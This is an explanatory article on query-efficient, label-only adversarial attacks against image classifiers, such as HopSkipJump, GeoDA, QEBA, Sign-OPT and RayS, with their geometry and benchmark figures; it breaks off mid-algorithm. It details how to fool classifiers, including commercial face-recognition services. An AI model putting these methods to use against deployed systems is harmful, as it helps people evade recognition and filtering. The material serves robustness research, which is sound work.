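# Query-efficient minimum-L2 hard-label attacks on image classifiers, compared with sign-based attacks

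## What is a minimum-L2 attack that sees only labels?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would still label it correctly, but the classifier gets it wrong. A hard-label attack creates adversarial examples by submitting images to the classifier and seeing only the labels it returns. A minimum-L2 hard-label attack looks for the alteration with the smallest Euclidean (L2) length that changes the label. Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure how easily a classifier can be fooled. The classifier is fragile at an image if a short alteration changes the label, and probably sturdy there if even a good attack needs a long one.

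The alterations can be very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to an image by moving each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They chose the direction of each step by looking inside the network, whereas a hard-label attacker has to find a suitable direction using only the labels it returns.

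### What the attacker sees

An image classifier takes as input a list of $d$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses these numbers to compute a score for every class, and its label is the class with the highest score. Papers on these attacks often use test images from three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits with $d = 28 \times 28 = 784$. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures with $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which experimenters commonly resize so that $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$.

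Attacks differ in how much of this computation the attacker must observe. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute a gradient, the vector that gives the effect of each pixel value on the network's error. A score-based attacker has no weights but sees the scores of all classes. A transfer attacker trains a substitute network, attacks that, and hopes the result also fools the original network. A hard-label attacker sees only the top class. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 attacks that need no access to the weights, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) classify hard-label attacks as "decision based", the other common name for them.

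In a hard-label attack, each query submits one image and returns one label, and the main expense is the number of queries. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first hard-label attack to work on networks of ImageNet size. It needed about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, where the white-box attack DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, noted that Google's image-recognition service then accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take about eleven hours. When Chen and his co-authors compared the efficiency of several hard-label attacks, they allowed each at most 25,000 queries per image. By 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*,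 considered limits below 100 queries worth designing for.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance, such as "dalmatian" for a picture of a cat. Targeted attacks are much harder. With 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the typical targeted perturbation that Chen and colleagues found was about thirteen times as long as the typical untargeted one. Part of the gap arises because their untargeted attack starts from the original image blended with just enough random noise to change the label, while their targeted attack starts from an unrelated picture of the target class.

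### Two norms and two problems

Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one and $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L2 and L-infinity can rank two perturbations differently. Take an image of three grey pixels. Perturbation A changes one pixel, $(0.3, 0, 0)$, and perturbation B changes all three, $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$. In L2, A has length 0.3 and B has length $\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$, so A is smaller. In L-infinity, A has length 0.3 and B has length 0.2, so B is smaller. L-infinity depends only on the largest change to any pixel, while L2 counts every change and gives large ones disproportionate weight.

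With $f$ for the classifier and $y$ for the correct label, the minimum-norm problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

In the fixed-limit problem, the experimenter sets a limit $\epsilon$ beforehand, and any $\delta$ with $f(x+\delta)\neq y$ and $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ will do. The answer is therefore yes or no, whereas the answer to the minimum-norm problem is a length. Either problem can use either norm, but hard-label papers mostly use L2 for the minimum-norm problem and L-infinity for the fixed-limit problem.

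An attack that suits one problem can do poorly on the other. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that Goodfellow et al. used on GoogLeNet, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to produce minimal perturbations.

A true solution to the minimum-norm problem would settle the fixed-limit problem for every $\epsilon$ at once, but only if both problems use the same norm. Suppose A and B above both change the label and the limit is 0.25 in L-infinity. An attack that minimises L2 returns A, which breaks the limit, even though B satisfies it. Practical attacks return only the shortest perturbation they have found so far, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. A better attack or a larger query budget may lower that bound.

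### Ray distance and bisection

White-box attacks solve these problems by following the gradient of a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the attack gets closer to success. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that a loss computed from the label alone is a step function, which changes only where the label changes. A small change to the image nearly always leaves this loss the same, so its gradient doesn't show how to improve the attack.

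Their attack, known as OPT, replaces the loss with a distance. Choose a direction $\theta$, walk from the original image along it, and record how far one must go before the label changes:

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\!\left(x + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\right) \neq y\right\}.$$

This is the ray distance. In the targeted version, the condition becomes $f(\cdot) = t$ for the chosen label $t$. Since the formula divides $\theta$ by its length, $g(\theta)$ is the L2 norm of the perturbation, so minimising $g$ over all directions is equivalent to solving the minimum-norm problem. This reformulation helps because $g$ usually varies continuously, unlike the label.

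A toy classifier from the same work takes two numbers and returns label 1 if $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \ge 0.4$ and label 0 otherwise, so its decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, is a circle of radius 0.632. Every point near the starting point $(0.3, 0)$ has label 0, so an attacker can't tell from the labels there which way to move. The ray distance from the starting point, however, is 0.332 to the right, 0.557 straight up and 0.932 to the left, and it changes smoothly in between. An attacker who can evaluate $g$ can turn the ray a little, check whether the distance shrank, and repeat.

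The attacker locates the boundary along a ray by bisection, starting with the original image, which has the correct label, and a point on the ray with a wrong label. A query at the midpoint shows which half contains the change, and the attacker discards the other half. In the toy example, going straight up from $(0.3, 0)$, suppose the wrongly labelled point is at distance 1. A query at 0.5 returns the correct label, so the boundary lies beyond it. Queries at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 all return the wrong label, so after four queries the range has narrowed from $[0, 1]$ to $[0.5, 0.5625]$. In general, $k$ queries shrink an interval of length $R$ to $R/2^k$. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting interval. The attacker then keeps the far end of the final interval, because the classifier mislabels the image there.

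Bisection finds a point where the label changes, but not always the nearest one, because a ray can enter a region with a wrong label, leave it and enter another. Cheng and colleagues therefore first walk outward in equal steps until the label changes, then bisect only within the last step. This can still miss a region thinner than the step. Later in the attack, when a new direction differs little from the old one, they start from the old distance and increase or decrease it by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two queries. That interval is only about 1% of the distance, so ten halvings locate the boundary to within roughly one part in 100,000.

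How precise bisection must be depends on how the attack uses the point it returns. HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright) probes the neighbourhood of that point, so the point has to lie very close to the boundary. For L2, the bisection stops when the interval has shrunk to $d^{-3/2}$ of its starting length, which takes 18 halvings for CIFAR-10 and 26 for ImageNet. A single bisection of that length uses few queries, but an optimiser that evaluates $g$ thousands of times has to repeat it for each evaluation. In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) attribute OPT's large query totals to the "tens of queries" in each evaluation.

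### Median distance and success rate

Researchers report the outcome of these attacks in two ways. For the minimum-norm problem, they usually give the median L2 distance at a query budget. They run the attack on many images, stop each run after the same number of queries, and take the middle value of the perturbation lengths. Sign-OPT argues that this measure suits hard-label attacks because they start from an image the classifier mislabels and then shorten the perturbation, so they have an adversarial example whenever they stop.

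The budget belongs to the result, as the medians that Chen and colleagues published in 2019 for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures show:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

OPT finds much smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries and much larger ones at 20,000. Dividing a distance by $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$ and multiplying by 255 gives the typical change in each pixel value, in brightness levels out of 255. A distance of 36.86 is about 24 levels, which is visible noise, and 0.84 is about half a level. Not every paper reports distances this way. Brendel and colleagues report the median squared distance divided by the number of pixel values, and the OPT paper reports averages, which a few images that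 need large perturbations can pull upward.

The other reported measure is the success rate at a fixed distance limit $\epsilon$, the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within that limit and the query budget. Unlike a median, it can be converted into the classifier's accuracy under attack, which equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate.

Which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on the measure reported. Suppose attack P reaches distances of 0.4, 0.4, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on five images, and attack Q reaches 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 3 and 3. Q has the better median, 0.9 against 1.1. At a distance limit of 0.5, P succeeds on two images and Q on none. At 1.0, Q leads by three to two, and at 1.5, P leads by five to three. Chen and his co-authors also plot the success rate against the whole range of limits, which avoids having to pick one.

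### Three meanings of "sign"

Several attacks in this field have "sign" in their name or at their core, and they use it for different things.

Despite its name, Sign-OPT is a minimum-L2 attack. The sign is that of a directional derivative of the ray distance $g$. To find it, the attacker turns the ray slightly, by a random vector $u$, and makes one query at the old distance. If the label is still correct, the boundary is further away in the new direction and the sign is $+1$; if the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer and the sign is $-1$. Cheng and colleagues weight many random vectors by their signs and add them up. The resulting direction can have any real numbers as entries, so different pixels can move by different amounts.

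*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) restricts every entry of the direction $\theta$ to $+1$ or $-1$, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down, and the search runs over $2^d$ possible patterns. Chen and Gu count a success when the L-infinity norm of the perturbation is at most $\epsilon$. The term "sign-based attack" properly means RayS or one of its successors, such as the 2026 method of Liu and Zhang's group.

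FGSM uses the sign of the gradient of the network's loss $J$, and its perturbation is $\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. A small perturbation changes the loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i\, \partial J/\partial x_i$. If no $|\delta_i|$ may exceed $\epsilon$, each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has magnitude $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its derivative, however small that derivative is. The loss then rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that this sum can grow in proportion to the number of pixel values while the L-infinity norm stays at $\epsilon$, and they considered this the main reason adversarial examples exist.

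FGSM uses the model's weights to compute the signs of the loss gradient. SignHunter, which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) introduced in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, estimates the same signs from queries that return the value of the loss. A label does not reveal the loss, so SignHunter is a score-based attack, whereas RayS needs only labels. Both attacks produce a pattern of equal steps up and down, and Liu and colleagues argue that a RayS-type search approaches the gradient's signs if it has enough queries.

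### Why evaluators use labels alone

An attack that ignores gradients is useful even to researchers testing their own classifier, who have the weights and can compute gradients, because a defence can spoil the gradient without making the classifier any harder to fool. The standard example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, softened by a parameter called the temperature. When the second network is then used at temperature 1, the inputs to its final layer are larger by a factor equal to the training temperature. The probabilities saturate at 0 and 1, and the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. In early results, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. But multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the labels and the decision boundaries stay the same.

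In 2017, Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, using only labels, on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. FGSM failed on both networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded on both. With distillation, its median squared distance rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10. The paper describes these sizes as "fairly similar". Converted to lengths, the increases are about 8% and 52%, so distillation may have made the CIFAR-10 network slightly more robust, though far less than FGSM's failure suggested. White-box attackers could also succeed by taking gradients of the scores before the final layer, but they had to know to do this, which the label-only attack did not require.

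In 2020, Chen and Gu found the same pattern in newer defences. On some of them, accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under projected gradient descent, the most popular white-box test, which repeats small gradient steps within the limit. Label-only attacks also work on models that have no gradient. Cheng and colleagues used OPT with at most 30,000 queries to fool classifiers made of many decision trees.

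Label-only attacks fail against real defences, as other attacks do. The main such defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. Against an MNIST network trained this way, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 11.0% of the time with 50,000 queries, and a white-box attack that repeats FGSM in small steps succeeded 7.4% of the time. The agreement is reassuring, but an image could still have an adversarial example that both attacks missed.

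One weakness of hard-label attacks is that they depend on a fixed decision boundary. Chen and his co-authors tested a defence that labels random points around the submitted image and returns the majority vote. Near the boundary, the same image can then get different labels on different queries, so bisection sometimes discards the wrong half of the search interval. HopSkipJump was unstable against this defence until they loosened its stopping threshold to 0.01, which takes about seven halvings to reach.

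## What can labels reveal about the direction to the decision boundary?

Picture the decision boundary near an image as a flat wall at distance $r^*$. The shortest perturbation that changes the label has length $r^*$ and runs along the normal vector $w$, which has length 1 and points straight from the original image towards the wall. A hard-label attacker doesn't know $w$ and has to set off in some other direction $v$, also of length 1. A walk of length $\lambda$ along $v$ brings the attacker closer to the wall by $\lambda\,(w \cdot v)$, so the ray distance is

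$$g(v) = \frac{r^*}{c}, \qquad c = w \cdot v.$$

Here $c$ is the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. With an alignment of 0.5, the perturbation is twice as long as it needs to be, and with 0.1 it is ten times as long. If $c$ is zero or negative, the ray never reaches the boundary. On a flat boundary, raising the alignment is therefore the only way to reduce the L2 norm through the choice of direction. The normal vector also matters on a smooth curved boundary, because the shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle.

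Guessing a direction at random works very badly because its alignment with any fixed $w$ is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random direction each of the $d$ squared entries averages $1/d$, and the alignment behaves like a single entry before squaring. Its typical size is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for ImageNet. Half of all random directions point away from the wall and never reach it, and on ImageNet the others typically need a perturbation about 388 times as long as the shortest one. These figures, and those below for which no paper is named, come from calculations with the flat model, not from experiments.

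### How flat are real boundaries?

Curvature measures how far a boundary is from flat. Slicing the boundary at a point along a tangent direction gives a curve, whose curvature there is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. Each boundary point has $d-1$ mutually perpendicular tangent directions, called the principal directions, whose curvatures determine how the boundary curves in every direction at that point.

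Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed these curvatures for two small networks, LeNet and NiN, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 images, they followed the shortest perturbation they could find to the boundary and measured the curvatures there. On average, the large majority were close to zero. A few directions were strongly curved, some one way and some the other.

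A boundary of this shape looks nearly flat to random probes. A random perturbation spreads its length evenly over all directions, so its effect depends on the mean curvature, which is small because thousands of the curvatures are near zero and only a few are large. Rahmati et al. (2020) based their attack, *GeoDA*, on this low mean curvature.

But adversarial perturbations lie disproportionately in the directions in which the decision boundary curves most. Fawzi's group collected the most curved directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary near 1,000 other images was curved along the same ones. They then projected perturbations onto the space spanned by the 200 strongest shared directions. The projection kept 0.25 of the length of random noise, compared with 0.64 of the length of adversarial perturbations on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN.

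Newer measurements are consistent with much of this. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) argue in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that earlier curvature estimates contained errors, and they checked their own formula on simple surfaces of known shape. At boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, they always found both positive and negative curvatures. Curvatures were notably larger in the directions where the boundary is closest than in random directions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, so the flat model should suit adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones.

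The evidence has two gaps. The first concerns ReLU units, which many image classifiers use and which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that its curvature is, strictly speaking, zero or undefined everywhere. Attacks depend in practice on whether the boundary stays close to a plane over the distance of a probe. The second gap concerns image size, because the curvature profiles above come from CIFAR-10, while the attacks usually target ImageNet classifiers. The support for a nearly flat boundary on ImageNet is mostly indirect and comes from attacks that assume flatness and find short perturbations.

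### Turning labels into a direction

Suppose the attacker has found a boundary point $x_B$ by bisection. If the boundary is flat, adding a small perturbation $\eta$ to $x_B$ produces a wrong label when $w \cdot \eta$ is positive and the correct label when it is negative. Each query thus reveals the sign of $w \cdot \eta$.

The attacker draws $N$ random perturbations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_N$, with every entry an independent Gaussian number of mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by a small scale factor that doesn't affect the direction. Set $\rho_i = +1$ if $x_B + \eta_i$ gets a wrong label and $\rho_i = -1$ if it gets the correct one. The estimate is

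$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i\,\eta_i .$$

The attack adds the perturbations that crossed the boundary and subtracts the others, so every term in the sum points at least slightly towards the misclassified side.

For example, an attacker might test four perturbations of a two-pixel image with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$: $(1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$, $(-1, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. The first and last have a positive product with $w$ and produce wrong labels. The other two produce the correct label, so the attacker reverses them to $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0.5)$. After these reversals, the average of the four is $(0.375, 0.625)$, whose alignment with $w$ is 0.99.

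Four labels suffice in two dimensions, but many more are necessary for a real image. To find out how many, split the estimate into a part along $w$ and a part perpendicular to it:

- Along $w$, each term contributes $|w \cdot \eta_i|$, the absolute value of a Gaussian number, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. These contributions are all positive, so averaging preserves them.
- In each of the $d-1$ perpendicular directions, the entries are as often positive as negative. They tend to cancel, and the average of $N$ of them has variance $1/N$. Together they have a squared length of about $d/N$.

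The alignment is the first part divided by the length of the whole:

$$c \approx \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi + d/N}} .$$

| Labels $N$ | Alignment, CIFAR-10 | Alignment, ImageNet | Ray distance, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 | $49\,r^*$ |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.065 | $15\,r^*$ |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.20 | $5\,r^*$ |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.55 | $1.8\,r^*$ |

On ImageNet, using a hundred labels instead of a random guess reduces the distance from 388 to 49 times the minimum. While $N$ is much smaller than $d$, the alignment grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. An alignment of 0.9 on ImageNet would take about a million labels at a single boundary point.

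Chance has little effect on these numbers. Rahmati and colleagues proved a bound on the error of $\hat{\mu}$ that holds for any finite $N$. When the entries have variance 1, its main term is $\sqrt{d/N}$, as in the denominator above. A second term depends on the accepted probability that the bound fails. On ImageNet, with that probability set to 1%, the second term adds less than 1% to the bound.

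HopSkipJump, from Chen and colleagues, uses nearly the same estimator, but with random vectors of length 1 instead of Gaussian ones. This makes almost no difference in high dimensions, because Gaussian vectors there all have nearly the same length. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) analysed a version whose random vectors are perpendicular to one another. For sampling in all $d$ dimensions, they derived an expected alignment of $c_d\sqrt{N/d}$ in the limit of very small perturbations, where $c_d$ is between $2/\pi$ and 1. This formula also gives an alignment of about 0.02 for 100 queries on ImageNet.

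### Errors from sampling off the boundary

The derivation places $x_B$ exactly on the boundary, but bisection stops a small distance $h$ into the wrongly labelled side. From there, a perturbation restores the correct label only if it moves more than $h$ back towards the original image. A random perturbation of length $\delta$ moves only about $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ along the normal. If this distance is much less than $h$, every query returns a wrong label and the attacker learns nothing about $w$.

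Longer perturbations cross the gap but are affected by the boundary's curvature. Rahmati and colleagues showed both problems by making 1,000 queries around one boundary point at different perturbation sizes. No image got the correct label with very small perturbations, or with very large ones, where the noise itself fooled the classifier. A flat boundary would have split the large perturbations about evenly, so the boundary is approximately flat only over a limited distance. Their attack uses an intermediate size, at which about half of the labels are correct.

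Chen and colleagues worked out how the size should depend on the image. Let $S$ be the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the correct class, which is zero on the boundary, and let $L$ limit how fast the gradient of $S$ can change. They proved that at a boundary point, the alignment between the average result of the estimator and the true normal is at least

$$1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2 d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S\|_2^2}.$$

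This bound covers only the systematic error from curvature, not the random error from having few labels. To keep the systematic error from growing with image size, they set $\delta$ to the current distance from the original image divided by $d$. Their $d^{-3/2}$ stopping rule for bisection follows from that choice and keeps $h$ to at most about $\delta/\sqrt{d}$, the size of one typical step along the normal.

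Even so, the labels can be uneven. In the worst case under this rule, about 84% of the queries return a wrong label and 16% the correct one. The plain average then contains a large share of $\eta_1 + \dots + \eta_N$, the sum of the perturbations without any signs, which is pure noise. Chen and his co-authors remove it by centring the labels, that is, subtracting their mean $\bar\rho$:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{centred}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\rho_i - \bar\rho)\,\eta_i .$$

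The rare labels now carry more weight than the common ones. This makes sense because a perturbation that got back across the boundary when most did not must have had an unusually large component along the normal.

Under the flat model with $N$ much smaller than $d$, if $h$ equals one typical step along the normal, the alignment falls to 83% of its value on the boundary with centring and to 61% without it. If $h$ equals two typical steps, the figures are 45% and 14%. Centring changes little when the labels are nearly balanced. It provably reduces the variance once the expected label differs from zero by more than an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.1 for 100 queries.

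Experiments on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network tested the choice of perturbation size and the use of centring by comparing the estimated gradients with the true gradient. Among perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 100 times the recommended one, the recommended size gave the highest average alignment with the true gradient. Centring improved the estimates further, most at poorly chosen sizes.

Such small perturbations can fail in practice. At a distance of 10 from an ImageNet picture, the recommended $\delta$ changes each pixel value by less than one twenty-thousandth of a brightness level in an 8-bit image file. After rounding, a service that accepts only such files would receive the same picture every time. When Li and colleagues attacked two commercial face-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure, they rounded each perturbed image before sending it and averaged the rounded perturbations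 instead of the intended ones. The average then uses the perturbations the service received, but these still have to be large enough to survive rounding.

### Sampling in a smaller subspace

The slow progress on ImageNet comes from the term $d/N$, the noise in directions perpendicular to the normal. An attacker can reduce this term by drawing perturbations from a subspace with $n$ dimensions, where $n$ is smaller than $d$. For example, the attacker can draw random noise at $28 \times 28$ pixels in three colour channels, so $n = 2{,}352$, and smoothly enlarge it to $224 \times 224$.

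The labels then depend only on the part of $w$ that lies inside the subspace, its projection. Let $p$ be the length of that projection, between 0 and 1. The estimator finds the direction of the projection as if the image had $n$ dimensions, and the projection itself has alignment $p$ with the normal. Together,

$$c \approx p \cdot \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi + n/N}} .$$

With 2,352 dimensions and 100 labels, this is $0.16\,p$, compared with 0.02 for sampling in the whole space. Sampling in the subspace gives a higher value when $p$ exceeds about 0.127, which is when the subspace holds more than about 1.6% of the normal's squared length.

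A random subspace falls just short of that low threshold. On average it holds a share $n/d$ of the normal's squared length, which here is $2{,}352/150{,}528$, or 1.56%. Reducing the number of dimensions at random removes noise and signal in nearly the same proportion, so the reduction helps only if the chosen subspace holds more of the normal than a random one does on average.

Such subspaces do exist. The 200 shared directions that Fawzi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 are 6.5% of the dimensions, yet on LeNet they account for about 41% of the squared length of an adversarial perturbation. With 100 labels, sampling within these directions would give an alignment of about 0.31, compared with 0.14 in the whole space. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), by the same researchers, studies perturbations that fool a network on many images at once, and also reports that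 normal vectors at different boundary points approximately span a subspace. But Fawzi's group found the 200 directions using the network's derivatives, which a hard-label attacker doesn't have.

QEBA relies on general knowledge of images instead. It runs HopSkipJump with a different source of random perturbations, and Li and colleagues tried three:

- Noise drawn at a quarter of the resolution in each direction and stretched to full size. They expected this to work because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.
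- Low frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine.
- The main patterns in gradients from five other networks, which they averaged for each of 280,000 images and reduced by principal component analysis.

Each subspace had 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the total. For a subspace of this size, the paper puts $p$ at 0.5 and the alignment with 100 queries at about 0.06. These numbers are inconsistent, because the paper's formula gives an alignment of 0.04 for $p = 0.5$. The formula gives 0.06 only if 0.5 is the share of the squared length, in which case $p$ is 0.71. Both values of $p$ are well above the 0.25 that a random subspace of this size would have.

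To test how much this improves a complete attack, they ran targeted attacks on ResNet-18, an 18-layer ImageNet network, with 50 pairs of images. They limited the average squared change per pixel value to 0.001 and 0.0001, which correspond to L2 distances of about 12.3 and 3.9. The table gives the success rates.

| L2 limit | Queries | HopSkipJump | Stretched noise | Low frequencies | Gradient patterns |
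|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 12.3 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 12.3 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 3.9 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 3.9 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces clearly beat the full space. The differences among the three are mostly too small to interpret, since one pair of images accounts for two percentage points. At the tighter limit, QEBA with stretched noise or low frequencies did about as well with 10,000 queries as HopSkipJump did with 20,000, and at the looser limit the saving was slightly smaller. The flat model predicts a larger saving for a single estimate. With $p = 0.5$, full-space sampling would need about four times as many queries to match the subspace. The observed saving may be smaller partly because both attacks also use queries for bisection and for choosing step lengths, which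 a better subspace doesn't reduce.

The gradient patterns took far more work than the other two subspaces and did no better. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients were too few to find the main directions in a 150,528-dimensional space. A follow-up, *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, extends the analysis to nonlinear maps from a low-dimensional space into image space and gives conditions under which these outperform linear maps.

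### When the subspace misses the normal

The alignment of an estimate from a subspace can't exceed $p$, however many labels the attacker collects. A subspace that contains 1% of the normal's squared length has $p = 0.1$, and a ray confined to it must travel at least $10\,r^*$ to reach a flat boundary. If the normal is orthogonal to the subspace, all perturbations in the subspace run parallel to the boundary, and the labels carry no information about $w$.

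With enough queries, sampling in the whole space therefore gives a better estimate than sampling in any subspace that misses part of the normal. If the subspace's 2,352 dimensions hold 4% of the normal's squared length, then at 100 labels the subspace estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.032 with the normal, compared with 0.02 for the whole space. The two are equal at about 6,000 labels per estimate. If the subspace holds 25% of the squared length, they are equal at about 74,000 labels, which is more than most attacks use on an image in total.

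GeoDA's results follow this pattern. Rahmati and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 with 350 ImageNet images, once drawing perturbations from the whole space and once from low frequencies only. With 1,000 queries, the median L2 distance was 11.76 for the whole space and 8.16 for low frequencies. The distances were 3.35 and 2.51 with 5,000 queries, and 1.06 and 1.01 with 20,000. The reduction from using low frequencies therefore shrank from 31% at 1,000 queries to 5% at 20,000. A limit on the alignment would produce this, but the two versions could also have converged because both were approaching the shortest possible adversarial perturbation.

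A poor subspace introduces error when these attacks are used to measure robustness. A classifier whose normal vectors lie mostly in high frequencies would seem more robust under a low-frequency attack than it is, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the labels alone that the subspace was at fault. Running the attack in the full space as well is a partial check, but it takes more queries.

Another remedy is to favour some directions without excluding the rest. In a variant of GeoDA, the attacker computes a normal vector $u$ on a different network, to which they have full access, and draws perturbations that vary more along $u$ than in other directions. With a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the estimator then tends towards

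$$\beta\,w + (1-\beta)\,(u \cdot w)\,u .$$

The second term strengthens the estimate when $u$ is close to the true normal and vanishes when $u$ is perpendicular to it, in which case the estimate still tends towards $w$. Rahmati and colleagues took $u$ from ResNet-34 to attack ResNet-50 and report that this significantly improved the estimated normal.

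## How do HopSkipJump and GeoDA use an estimated normal vector?

HopSkipJump and GeoDA both find a boundary point, estimate the normal vector there from labels, then use it to reach a boundary point closer to the original image. HopSkipJump adds the estimated normal to the current perturbation, which turns the perturbation partway towards the normal. GeoDA discards the current perturbation and starts again from the original image, moving along the estimated normal. Both improve on the older Boundary Attack, which does not estimate a normal vector.

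### The random walk of the Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels. In an untargeted attack, the image is noise, with every pixel value drawn at random from the full range, and in a targeted attack it is any picture of the target class.

From there the attack repeats two small moves. It first moves in a random direction, staying at the same distance from the original image. If the classifier still mislabels the result, the attack takes a short step towards the original and queries again. It keeps the new image if the label is still wrong and otherwise goes back to the old one.

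The attack adjusts both step lengths. On a flat boundary, about half of short sideways moves should stay on the mislabelled side. A share far below half suggests that the boundary curves noticeably over the length of the move, so the attack shortens the move. The attack also shortens the inward step when that step fails too often, and it has converged once the inward step is close to zero.

Most of these queries achieve very little. About half of the sideways moves fail, and the attack gets no information about direction from them. Chen and colleagues identify this as one source of its inefficiency. When a move restores the correct label, the opposite move leads deeper into the mislabelled region, and HopSkipJump uses that information. The successful moves don't help much either, because a random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary. If the boundary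 is flat and the current perturbation is twice as long as it needs to be, the best move along a typical random direction shortens it by about 0.001%, so removing a tenth of its length takes more than 10,000 successful proposals.

With enough queries, though, the walk gets close to the best perturbations that white-box attacks find. In 2017, Brendel and his co-authors ran it to convergence against ResNet-50 on 250 ImageNet pictures. Its median perturbation, converted from a squared distance to a length, was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and about a third shorter than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Ten runs on one image ended at essentially two different perturbations of similar length, so even a converged run may have found only a local minimum.

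### One iteration of HopSkipJump

In iteration $t$, $x_t$ is the boundary point, $r_t = \|x_t - x\|_2$ is its distance from the original image $x$, and $\hat{w}_t$ is the estimated normal, scaled to length 1. Each iteration starts with a mislabelled image $\tilde{x}_{t-1}$ from the previous iteration.

1. Bisect between $\tilde{x}_{t-1}$ and the original image to find the boundary point $x_t$.
2. Query $N_t$ random perturbations of length $\delta_t$ around $x_t$, and combine their labels into $\hat{w}_t$ with the centred estimator from the previous section. The sample count and the sampling radius are
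$$N_t = 100\sqrt{t}, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{\|\tilde{x}_{t-1} - x\|_2}{d}.$$
3. Step along the estimated normal to $\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \xi_t \hat{w}_t$, starting with the step size
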